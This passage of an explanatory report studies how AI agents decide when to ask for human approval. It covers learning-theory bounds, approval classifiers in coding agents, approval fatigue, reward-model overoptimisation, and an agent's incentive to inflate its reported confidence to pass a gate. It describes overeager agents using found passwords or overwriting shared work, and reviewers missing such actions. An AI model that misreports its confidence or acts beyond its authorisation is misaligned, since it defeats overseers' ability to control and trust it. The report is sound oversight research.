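This worst case requires a mentor whose choices in different sections are completely unrelated. Most people are more predictable, and the positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign every combination of two actions. The class "delete files older than some cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can put any one file on either side, but no cutoff deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated on a few values, an agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share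 of cases.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and does the following at each step:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation and lowers the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong action.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks up the action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took the *same* action. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
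4. If the situation is close enough, it takes the action.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits how bad each one can be. This test is stricter than the one in Confidence-Based Autonomy, which accepts any nearby demonstration. The agent can delete a file without asking only if the user has deleted a similar one. The test can still miss the spreadsheet of exported passwords, which resembles files the user has deleted.

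An agent with work to do must perform well as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent can't tell which is which without trying one. The paper proves that if the agent can ask a mentor, its average reward can approach the mentor's while the fraction of steps on which it asks falls to zero, even in a world with infinitely many states where mistakes can't be undone.

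The algorithm still combines a standard learner with a test for unfamiliar states. The proof's new step shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense will also earn good rewards. The earlier guarantee holds for every possible assignment of risks at once, including those in which the "catastrophe" is reaching states the mentor wouldn't have reached. An agent that meets this guarantee has to stay close to the mentor's path, so it collects similar rewards.

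The number of queries grows as

$$
T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},
$$

where $n$ is now the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, an agent that describes files by one feature would ask about 178 of its first 1,000 decisions. With ten features it would ask about 731, and halving that share would take about four million times as many decisions. The agent has to ask so often because it has to cover the whole space of situations with queries. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting from a set of existing examples would help, and they list the need for a perfect detector of unfamiliar states as a further limitation.

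### When the right model is missing

All of these guarantees assume that the candidates include the right rule. Suppose the user's real rule is to approve deleting generated files unless a colleague still needs them. None of the four rules about old and generated files includes that exception. The agent asks about the letter and the export, settles on "generated", and never asks again because no other candidates remain. It then deletes the charts that a colleague generated for tomorrow's presentation. The agent still stays within the query limit, but it is no longer always right.

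Random checks would expose the error. If the user refuses a deletion that the last remaining rule predicts they would approve, no candidate rules are left, which proves that the list was incomplete. Li and colleagues' algorithm can detect an empty list, but only a query can empty the list, and an agent with one candidate left sends no queries.

A longer list of rules is less likely to leave out the right one, but it makes the agent ask more. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 kinds of file and $2^{1024}$ possible rules. If the list contains all of them, then for any kind of file the agent hasn't asked about, half the remaining rules predict approval and half predict refusal, so the agent has to ask about every kind once. It can generalise from one kind to another only if the designer leaves some rules out, and each omission is an assumption about the user.

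Cohen and Hutter propose a list so large that leaving out the true model is hardly a concern, such as every model that a computer program could express, but the agent can't do the calculations this requires. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that in many practical settings no list will contain an exact model of a person. They think a good approximation would plausibly be enough, so that if the closest policy on the list rarely causes a given disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they don't prove this.

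In the MIRI talk on using machine learning to address AI risk, Taylor proposed a weaker assumption. Suppose $P$ is the set of prior probabilities the agent ideally ought to have for each possible rule $f$, and $Q$ is the set it actually has. The *grain of truth* assumption is

$$
Q(f)\ge\frac{1}{k}P(f)\quad\text{for every } f.
$$

The agent's prior can then be wrong, but it can't underrate any rule by more than a factor of $k$. If the ideal prior gives the rule about colleagues a probability of 10% and $k$ is 100, the agent's prior must give it at least 0.1%. This allows for bad judgement about which rules are likely, but not for a rule the designer never thought of, because the agent's prior gives that rule a probability of zero. Taylor described the early results as promising for some simple kinds of learning, but said the work was unfinished.

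### Which disagreements are worth a question

An agent can have the right model on its list and still ask about the wrong things first. Suppose a system learns what people value from examples of good and bad outcomes, and the examples leave open whether wind patterns matter, whether altitude matters, and whether human-shaped figures need to have brains. The system might spend a week asking about wind and another asking about altitude, and ask about brains only after its programmers have stopped answering. People find it obvious which question is most important, but the system can't tell this from disagreement among the candidate models, and the $n-1$ bound counts every query equally.

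A gate is less prone to this because it triggers questions only about pending decisions. But a file has many properties that could fit the record by accident, such as the length of its name or the day it was saved. If the list includes rules based on these properties, they will produce disagreements, and the agent will ask about files even when the user finds it obvious what to do with them. Giving such rules low prior weights helps an agent like Cohen and colleagues' imitator, which ignores policies with too little weight.

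In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a way to choose which features to ask about. Their robot learns how to carry a cup of coffee across a table from a person's demonstrations. If the person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. In their model, the demonstrations depend only on the product of how much the person cares about a feature and how much attention they paid to it, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two.

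The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator either controlled the feature or ignored it. It then names the features the person probably neglected ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. A language model first removes features that people probably wouldn't care about, so that the robot doesn't ask about them. In a simulation with four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a fork, the robot did at least as well as versions that asked about random features, and usually learned faster.

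A study with 12 people and a real robot arm gave weaker support. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it asked without an explanation, or showed what it had learned so far, the learned reward got slightly worse. But naming the feature helped only when the researchers gave the new demonstrations more weight for that feature. When they applied the extra weight in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. Participants also didn't think the explanations made the task less work, and only five of the 12 preferred them. The researchers chose the feature the robot named, so it was always the right one, and the study didn't test whether the robot could find it.

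A tidying agent could similarly ask "Does it matter whether a colleague still needs a file?" instead of "May I delete this chart?" An answer to the first question could rule out half the remaining candidates and settle what to do with hundreds of files. But Merker and colleagues assume that the robot's initial list of features includes the important ones. If the agent's list omits who uses each file, neither the measurements nor the language model will lead it to ask about colleagues.

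## Approval gates in coding agents and the people who answer them

Most of the methods so far assume that the overseer answers correctly. Much of the evidence on whether people do comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Until recently these agents asked before most commands, and users approved almost every request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of prompts. It describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. In 2026 the makers of several coding agents began using a language model to answer most of the prompts instead.

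### Who answers the prompts now

Claude Code's *auto mode*, now the default for interactive sessions, handles each action as follows:

1. If the user has written a rule that allows the action, forbids it or requires a question about it, that rule usually decides.
2. Otherwise, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from it, so that the agent can't argue for what it wants to do.
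4. The classifier's first stage gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err towards blocking.
5. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.
6. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

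The classifier either allows or blocks an action, and Anthropic has not published a confidence threshold for it. The system involves the user after repeated blocks, not when the classifier is unsure, so it handles a borderline action like any other. The agent may still decide to ask the user after a block.

Auto mode also has no model of the particular user. The classifier applies written rules to the current conversation and by default treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can change what is allowed during the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. Giving permission is harder because the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite, and the permission normally covers one action.

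Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar reviewer for OpenAI's Codex. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and the reviewer considers only actions that would go beyond those limits. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which rejects seven. The agent finds another way in four of those cases and stops to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

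Amazon's coding tool Kiro comes closer to the two-threshold gate. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) announced in November that a language model would review any action the user's rules don't cover. The model approves actions it judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it can't decide. According to its *Permissions* page, Kiro also asks the user whenever the reviewing model is unavailable. Claude Code instead refuses an action that has not received a verdict.

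In a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions. The model reviewed the other 30%, sending about 2% of those to the user and blocking fewer than 1%. Users therefore received roughly 6 questions per 1,000 actions. In an earlier sample from Kiro's command-line version, the tool had requested approval for 158 of every 1,000 actions, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but the drop is large. Giri and Raina don't report how often the reviewer wrongly approves an action or how uncertain it must be before it sends one to the user.

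### A gate that learns one user's tolerance

Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, works out a formal version of the three-way gate, this time with a model of the individual user. Each proposed action and its context form an input $x$, and an unknown function $f(x)$ measures how acceptable the user finds it. The probability of approval is

$$
P(\text{approve}\mid x)=\Phi(f(x)),
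$$

where $\Phi$ converts any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 98%. The gate learns $f$ from past approvals and refusals with a *Gaussian process*, a method that assumes similar inputs have similar values and gives both an estimate $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ at every point. Two cases count as similar if they involve similar tools, in similar contexts, at about the same time. The predicted probability of approval is approximately

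$$
\hat p(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).
$$

The gate allows the action if $\hat p$ is above an upper threshold, blocks it if $\hat p$ is below a lower one, and otherwise sends it to a person for approval.

The formula pulls the prediction towards 50% when the agent has seen few similar cases. Suppose two file deletions both have an estimate of $\mu=2$, but the agent has seen the user judge many files like the first and few like the second. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 for the first file and 2 for the second, $\hat p$ is 0.96 for the first and 0.81 for the second. With an upper threshold of 0.95, the agent deletes the first file and asks about the second. A tool with no history starts at the prior, which Ou sets so that the agent asks. Like the distance test, the formula works only as well as its measure of similarity.

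Ou tested the gate on simulated users who judged 1,500 actions in each of six runs. The runs involved 18 tools, and the user's tolerance changed abruptly halfway through. In the phase containing the change, the gate decided 68% of cases without asking the user, and 97.3% of those decisions were right. A version that learned about each tool separately decided almost every case without asking and was right 69% of the time. Over the phases that counted, users answered 508 questions with the gate, compared with 940 when the agent always asked.

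In tests with simulated users who never got tired, asking only in the uncertain range was slightly worse for learning the user's limits than asking the same number of questions at random. Accuracy near the boundary was 76.5%, compared with 78.4% for random asking. Ou had expected asking only in the uncertain range to be an efficient way to learn those limits. The gap also appeared when the user's tolerance never changed. Once the model becomes confident about a kind of action, it stops asking and can't correct itself, as with the shared-folder error.

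### What the second stage gained and lost

In March 2026 Anthropic evaluated auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real *overeager* actions. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but does something the user hasn't authorised, such as using a password it happened to find. The table also includes 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
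|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can turn blocks into approvals but never the reverse. It removed about 810 wrongful blocks per 10,000 actions and let through another 10% of the overeager ones. If a wrongful block is as bad as one question and an unwanted action is as bad as 20, the second stage is worth having as long as fewer than about 390 in 10,000 actions are overeager. If an unwanted action is as bad as 1,000 questions, that limit drops to about 8 in 10,000. The sample of 52 is too small to settle such a calculation, since a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

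In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the command would delete something or overwrite shared work, but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the branch's history, and someone who approved a similar action an hour earlier hasn't approved this one. A tidying agent would make the same mistake if it took "clear out the project folder" as permission to delete a colleague's drafts. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

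Users often don't state the limits of what an agent may do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests were deliberately unclear about scope. For example, one asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that only the user's own files counted. The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions that their agents proposed. They also blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so on these tasks a block was weak evidence of whether the user had authorised the action.

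Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model did not reliably help, because the missing information was about the user's wishes. Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating its limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
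|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell at once, which moving a threshold can't achieve. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users will leave things out. Claude Code's figures for out-of-scope actions are also based on only 24 cases. Some errors remained even when the reviewer correctly identified the limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

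The right response to a request like the one about experiment files is to ask the user which files count. A reviewer that can only allow or block actions can't ask. Kiro's reviewer can if it detects that information is missing, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

Replacing the user with a classifier makes sense only if the user's answers were not much better than the classifier's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

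Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Testers stopped six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

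Anthropic ran this study on its own product when it was about to make auto mode the default, and it chose the planted commands. A classifier probably recognises "clearly dangerous" commands best, as its much weaker results on unstated limits suggest. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Even so, these weaknesses can't easily account for a gap of 75 percentage points. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through.

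Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

Outside the laboratory, approval also rises with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who regularly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

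The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but someone with good reason to trust an agent would comment less too.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its results are less at odds with this advice than they may seem, because the study measured only how people click through one prompt after another, which is a different job from sitting down to review a single important change.

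### The cost rule with a fallible overseer

The original cost rule assumed that the overseer stops every unwanted action. Suppose instead that the overseer stops a share $h$ of them and still approves every wanted one. As before, $c$ is the cost of a query, $L$ the loss from an unwanted action, $b$ the gain from a wanted one and $p$ the probability that the user really wants the action. The options are now worth

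$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{act:}\quad & pb-(1-p)L\\
\text{ask:}\quad & pb-(1-p)(1-h)L-c\\
\text{refrain:}\quad & 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Asking prevents an expected loss of $(1-p)hL$ instead of $(1-p)L$. Acting therefore beats asking when

$$
p>1-\frac{c}{hL},
$$

and asking beats refraining when

$$
p>\frac{c+(1-h)L}{b+(1-h)L}.
$$

A less reliable overseer lowers the first threshold and raises the second, so the range in which the agent should ask shrinks from both ends. With $c=1$, $b=10$ and $L=20$:

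| Share of unwanted actions stopped, $h$ | Ask when $p$ is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 and 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.50 and 0.92 |
| 17% | 0.66 and 0.71 |
| 13.6% | never |
| 5% | never |

At the testers' average of 13.6%, acting beats asking above 0.63, and asking beats refraining only above 0.67. No probability satisfies both conditions for asking, so the agent should refrain below about 0.67 and act above it. The old draft in the shared folder, at 0.80, is an example. Asking about it would prevent an expected loss of $0.2\times0.136\times20=0.54$ and cost 1, so the agent does better to delete it. In general, asking is worth considering only if

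$$
h>c\left(\frac1b+\frac1L\right),
$$

which is 15% here. The testers were above this early in their sessions and below it later.

For irreplaceable files, the same overseer should make the agent more cautious. If $L$ is 1,000 and $h$ is 13.6%, the agent should ask only when $p$ is between 0.990 and 0.993, and leave the file alone when $p$ is lower. The agent would have asked a perfect overseer about the family photographs at 0.96, but asking this one would carry an expected loss of about 35 from photographs the overseer fails to save. The earlier advice to always ask when a loss is unbounded also fails, because an overseer who misses anything will eventually approve such a loss. The agent should then refrain or find a reversible alternative, such as moving the file to the Trash.

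The conclusion depends heavily on $h$, and the 13.6% figure comes from technical commands in somebody else's project. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action, each described in plain language, blocked 60% of these. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since people can welcome something they didn't ask for. With $h$ at 60%, asking is the best choice over a wide range. Users of a tidying agent might do better, because they know their own files.

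A classifier can take the overseer's place in the same formula. If it catches 89% of unwanted actions at a hundredth of the cost of a question, and $L$ is 20, the agent should submit an action for review unless $p$ is above 0.9994. This supports the practice of sending nearly every risky command to a classifier. The calculation leaves out wrongful blocks, however, and the catch rate $h$ again depends on the kind of action. Codex's reviewer stopped only 7% of the actions it should have on the tasks with unstated limits.

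### What a human model learns from habitual approvals

If the user presses "approve" out of habit, a human model trained on those answers learns the habit. Suppose, as in the shared-folder example, that the user would approve 79% of deletions there after a moment's thought, but stops only 13.6% of the unwanted ones when asked. The share of recorded approvals is then

$$
0.79+0.21\times(1-0.136)=0.97.
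$$

A model trained on these answers would give deletions of shared files a score of 0.97, which would match the recorded approval rate, but one in five of those deletions would still be unwanted. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent would stop asking before deleting shared files.

Recalibrating by folder doesn't help, because the labels are wrong. Random checks hardly help either if the same tired person answers them. Three or more refusals in 25 checks in shared folders would warn the designer, but the chance of getting them drops from 92% with careful answers to about 3% with the tired person's answers.

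If the designer knew $h$, they could work back from the observed approval rate $q$ to the real one:

$$
p=1-\frac{1-q}{h}.
$$

But a small error in $h$ changes the result a lot. If the user approves 97.1% of requests, the formula gives 83% when $h$ is 17%, the testers' rate early in a session, and 42% when $h$ is 5%, their rate late in a session. The same approval record could therefore come from a folder where most deletions are welcome or one where most are not. The overall approval rate of about 97% in Claude Code and Kiro is uninformative for the same reason. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but the rate would be much the same if users had missed many harmful ones.

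Learning from recent answers can make the problem worse. Ou's gate gives recent answers more weight, reasoning that users become more permissive as they come to trust an agent. Users also become more permissive when they stop reading the prompts, and approvals alone can't distinguish the two. The gate would allow more actions without asking just as the user's answers became less reliable. Yu and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with code reviewers and used the number of comments as a second signal. A gate could record how long the user looked at a request or whether they opened the file, and give less weight to an approval that took half a second.

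Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on coding agents' approval requests. Participants examined requests more or less closely depending on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had. The study recommends that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Refusals are also ambiguous, because a user who rejects a command may object to that one step or to the agent's whole approach, and a record containing only "no" doesn't show which.

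Some interfaces let users make a single hurried answer permanent. In Claude Code, 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About 5% of active command-line users have written a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on. A model of the user's preferences should probably also treat such rules as evidence that the user was tired of prompts, not that they would approve everything the rules allow.

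### Fewer and better questions

The cost rule treats $h$ as fixed, but each question may affect how carefully the user answers the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges the first $C$ requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less likely to catch a dangerous action with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With $C=25$ and 125 actions, the best policy asked about 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while asking about every action let through 57%. Both miss rates are high because the risk-scoring model was weak on these deliberately difficult cases. The simulation shows how asking more can make a system less safe, though this result follows largely from the assumed fatigue.

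The penalty for asking a question should therefore include its effect on later answers. Suppose the agent will go on to ask about ten more files, each with an expected loss of 4 if nobody checks. If one extra question now lowers $h$ by two points, as in Turan's simulation, it adds $0.02\times10\times4=0.8$ to the expected loss, raising the question's total penalty from 1 to 1.8. The testers' rate fell more slowly, by about a quarter of a point per prompt, which would add only 0.1, but it started so low that it had little room to fall.

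Cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful. In Yan's study, one group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action. When a prompt about such an action appeared, the rule-setting group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the other group. The two groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later and its members saw only the prompts their own rules produced. A third group had a model filter out eight harmless actions and did no better than the group that saw all 18 prompts. The sessions lasted only minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

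The content of the question probably matters too. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to disagree with because people can object to it on taste alone, so the difference doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it does show that the same users don't approve everything they're shown.

Many permission requests give users too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users' reviews played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects on files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do.

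The system in *Shall We Approve?* deals with this by first running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reporting what changed. In one example, a command to clear old build files deletes only files that the program can recreate. In another project with different build instructions, the same command also deletes the source code. On a set of tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, harm resulted in 7.8% of cases with this system and in at least 35.3% with the six existing systems it was compared with. This system wrongly blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks.

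The reviewer in that experiment was a language model, so the result doesn't show that people would improve as much. But the same information should help a person. For example, a user might quickly approve "Delete the folder cache_old?" but would have a reason to look in the folder first if the prompt added, "It contains 412 files, and three of them have no other copy."

An agent could avoid the most questions by asking about the limits of a task instead of about each action. Before it starts, while the user is still paying attention, the tidying agent could ask, "Should I leave alone anything that other people can open?" When the agents in Yang and colleagues' experiments repeated all their maintenance tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

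But users may not want to decide such things in advance. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "never" or "ask" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond the task, participants approved two-thirds of them.

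## How optimisation makes the confidence score unreliable

So far, the tidying agent has handled files one at a time. An agent can also generate many plans, score each with its model of the user's preferences, and carry out the one with the highest score. High scores go both to plans the user would like and to plans the model overrates, so the chosen plan is more likely to be overrated than a typical one.

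Suppose the agent draws up 100 plans for a folder. The user would approve 98 of them, which the model scores at 0.97 each, and reject the other two, which it scores at 0.99. The model is 98% accurate, and its expected calibration error, computed with a single bin, is only about 0.01. But an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will always pick a bad one, and with a threshold of 0.95 it will never ask first. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would make the agent ask about the 98 good plans but not the two bad ones.

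This problem gets worse as the agent considers more plans. If 2% of the plans it could produce are overrated in this way, the chance that at least one of $N$ plans is overrated is $1-0.98^N$, which is 2% for one plan, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred.

A score that was calibrated at every value would prevent this, because the user would approve 99% of the plans scored at 0.99. The model in the example is miscalibrated only at the very top of its range. Ordinary tests include few plans that score that high, but an agent that maximises the score chooses nearly all its plans from that range.

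Even harmless random errors inflate the winner's score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the best-scoring of $K$ options is overrated on average by

$$
(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,
$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. Suppose the minutes that different plans save the user have a standard deviation of 3, and the model's errors have one of 4. Then $\sigma$ is 5 and $h^2$ is 0.36. The best of 100 plans looks 12.5 minutes better than average but is really only 4.5 minutes better. Searching still helps here, but a gate that relied on the winner's score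 would be far too optimistic.

### Evidence from reward models

Developers met this problem when they used reward models to train language models or choose among their answers. In *best-of-$N$* selection, a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. The output with the highest score is poor, but the language model writes it only 0.5% of the time. As $N$ grows, the average true reward of the selected answer first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the poor output appears in nearly every batch.

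*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that conservatively combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models could greatly reduce this problem, particularly when the training labels contained errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But even these ensembles gave some bad answers high scores, because every member made the same kind of mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing training queries by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random.

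Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examined which parts of the score range matter. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at score rank $u$, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The expected quality of the selected answer is

$$
V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.
$$

As $N$ grows, the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ moves towards the top ranks. At $N=64$, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1%. In the folder-plan example, $Q$ is 1 below rank 0.98 and 0 above it, so $V(N)=0.98^N$, the chance of avoiding a bad plan.

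The effect of heavy selection depends on how often the model makes very large errors. An extreme score can come from an excellent answer or a huge error. If errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that an extreme score is more likely to come from an excellent answer, and more selection keeps helping. If huge errors are more common, as in "heavy-tailed" distributions, extreme scores eventually become almost unrelated to quality, and selection does no better than a random choice. It can do worse than random if the model's errors vary most on bad answers, because those answers then produce most of the extreme scores.

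Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One of those six models was most accurate when it chose between two answers and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when it chose among 32. Three others did worse than a random choice even with two answers, and their accuracy had fallen by 8 to 17 points when they chose among 32.

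The problem was uncommon at this scale, and a model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers predicted it almost as well as a test of the top scores did. But a test with 32 answers can't show what would happen with 1,000. A defect in the top 0.1% of scores would hardly affect choices among 32 answers, but it would decide most choices among 1,000.

### When the agent's own report opens the gate

The human model in these examples makes honest mistakes. A further problem arises if the agent reports its own confidence, a gate uses that report, and training rewards the agent for getting through. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, model the agent's payoff as

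$$
V=w_C\,S(r,p)+w_A\,q(r)\,R.
$$

Here $p$ is the true probability that the action is right, $r$ is the confidence the agent reports, and $q(r)$ is the probability that the gate lets the action through. $S$ rewards calibration, for example with the Brier score, which makes the penalty for misreporting $(r-p)^2$. $R$ is the reward for the task, and $w_C$ and $w_A$ are the weights on calibration and on acting without asking.

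With a fixed threshold $\tau$, an agent whose true confidence is below $\tau$ gains by reporting $\tau$ whenever

$$
w_A R>w_C(\tau-p)^2.
$$

Suppose $w_C=1$, $w_AR=0.04$ and $\tau=0.95$. The agent reports 0.95 for every action with $p$ above 0.75. Deleting the old draft in the shared folder has a true approval probability of 0.80, so the agent deletes it without asking. The expected loss is 4, compared with a loss of 1 for asking.

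A designer who knows the weights can try to compensate by raising the threshold by $\sqrt{w_AR/w_C}$. Here that would put the threshold at 1.15, which no report can reach. Even with a threshold of 1, the agent would claim certainty whenever its true confidence was above 0.80. For a true cutoff of 0.95, compensation works only if $w_AR/w_C$ is at most 0.0025, and this limit shrinks as the cutoff gets stricter, so a smaller reward for acting is enough to make compensation fail.

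The trilemma itself concerns three properties:

- *Helpfulness*: the agent always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- *Calibration*: its reported confidence equals $p$ in every case.
- *Autonomy*: the gate always lets it act without asking.

The proof starts with a task whose best action has a $p$ below the threshold. An agent that is both helpful and calibrated chooses that action and reports $p$, so the gate stops it. Any two of the properties are possible together, because the agent can ask, exaggerate $p$, or switch to a less useful action that it is sure about, such as archiving the draft.

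This is a weak objection to confidence gates, since a gate exists to make the agent ask sometimes. The incentive to exaggerate is the more important result. The table lists the assumptions behind both results and what a designer can do about them.

| Assumption | Can a designer remove it? |
|---|---|
| Some tasks fall below the threshold | Only by lowering the threshold or giving the agent nothing but easy tasks |
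| Calibration must hold in every case | Yes, but the gate then stops working |
| The gate relies on the agent's report | Yes, by taking the score from a separate model |
| The agent gains by acting alone | Partly, by not rewarding it for avoiding questions |

A confidence score that is calibrated only on average isn't enough, because the agent could give every file the same score, as in the shared-folder example, and the gate couldn't use it to distinguish one file from another. The reward for acting is hard to remove completely, because an agent trained to finish tasks may finish fewer of them when it stops to ask.

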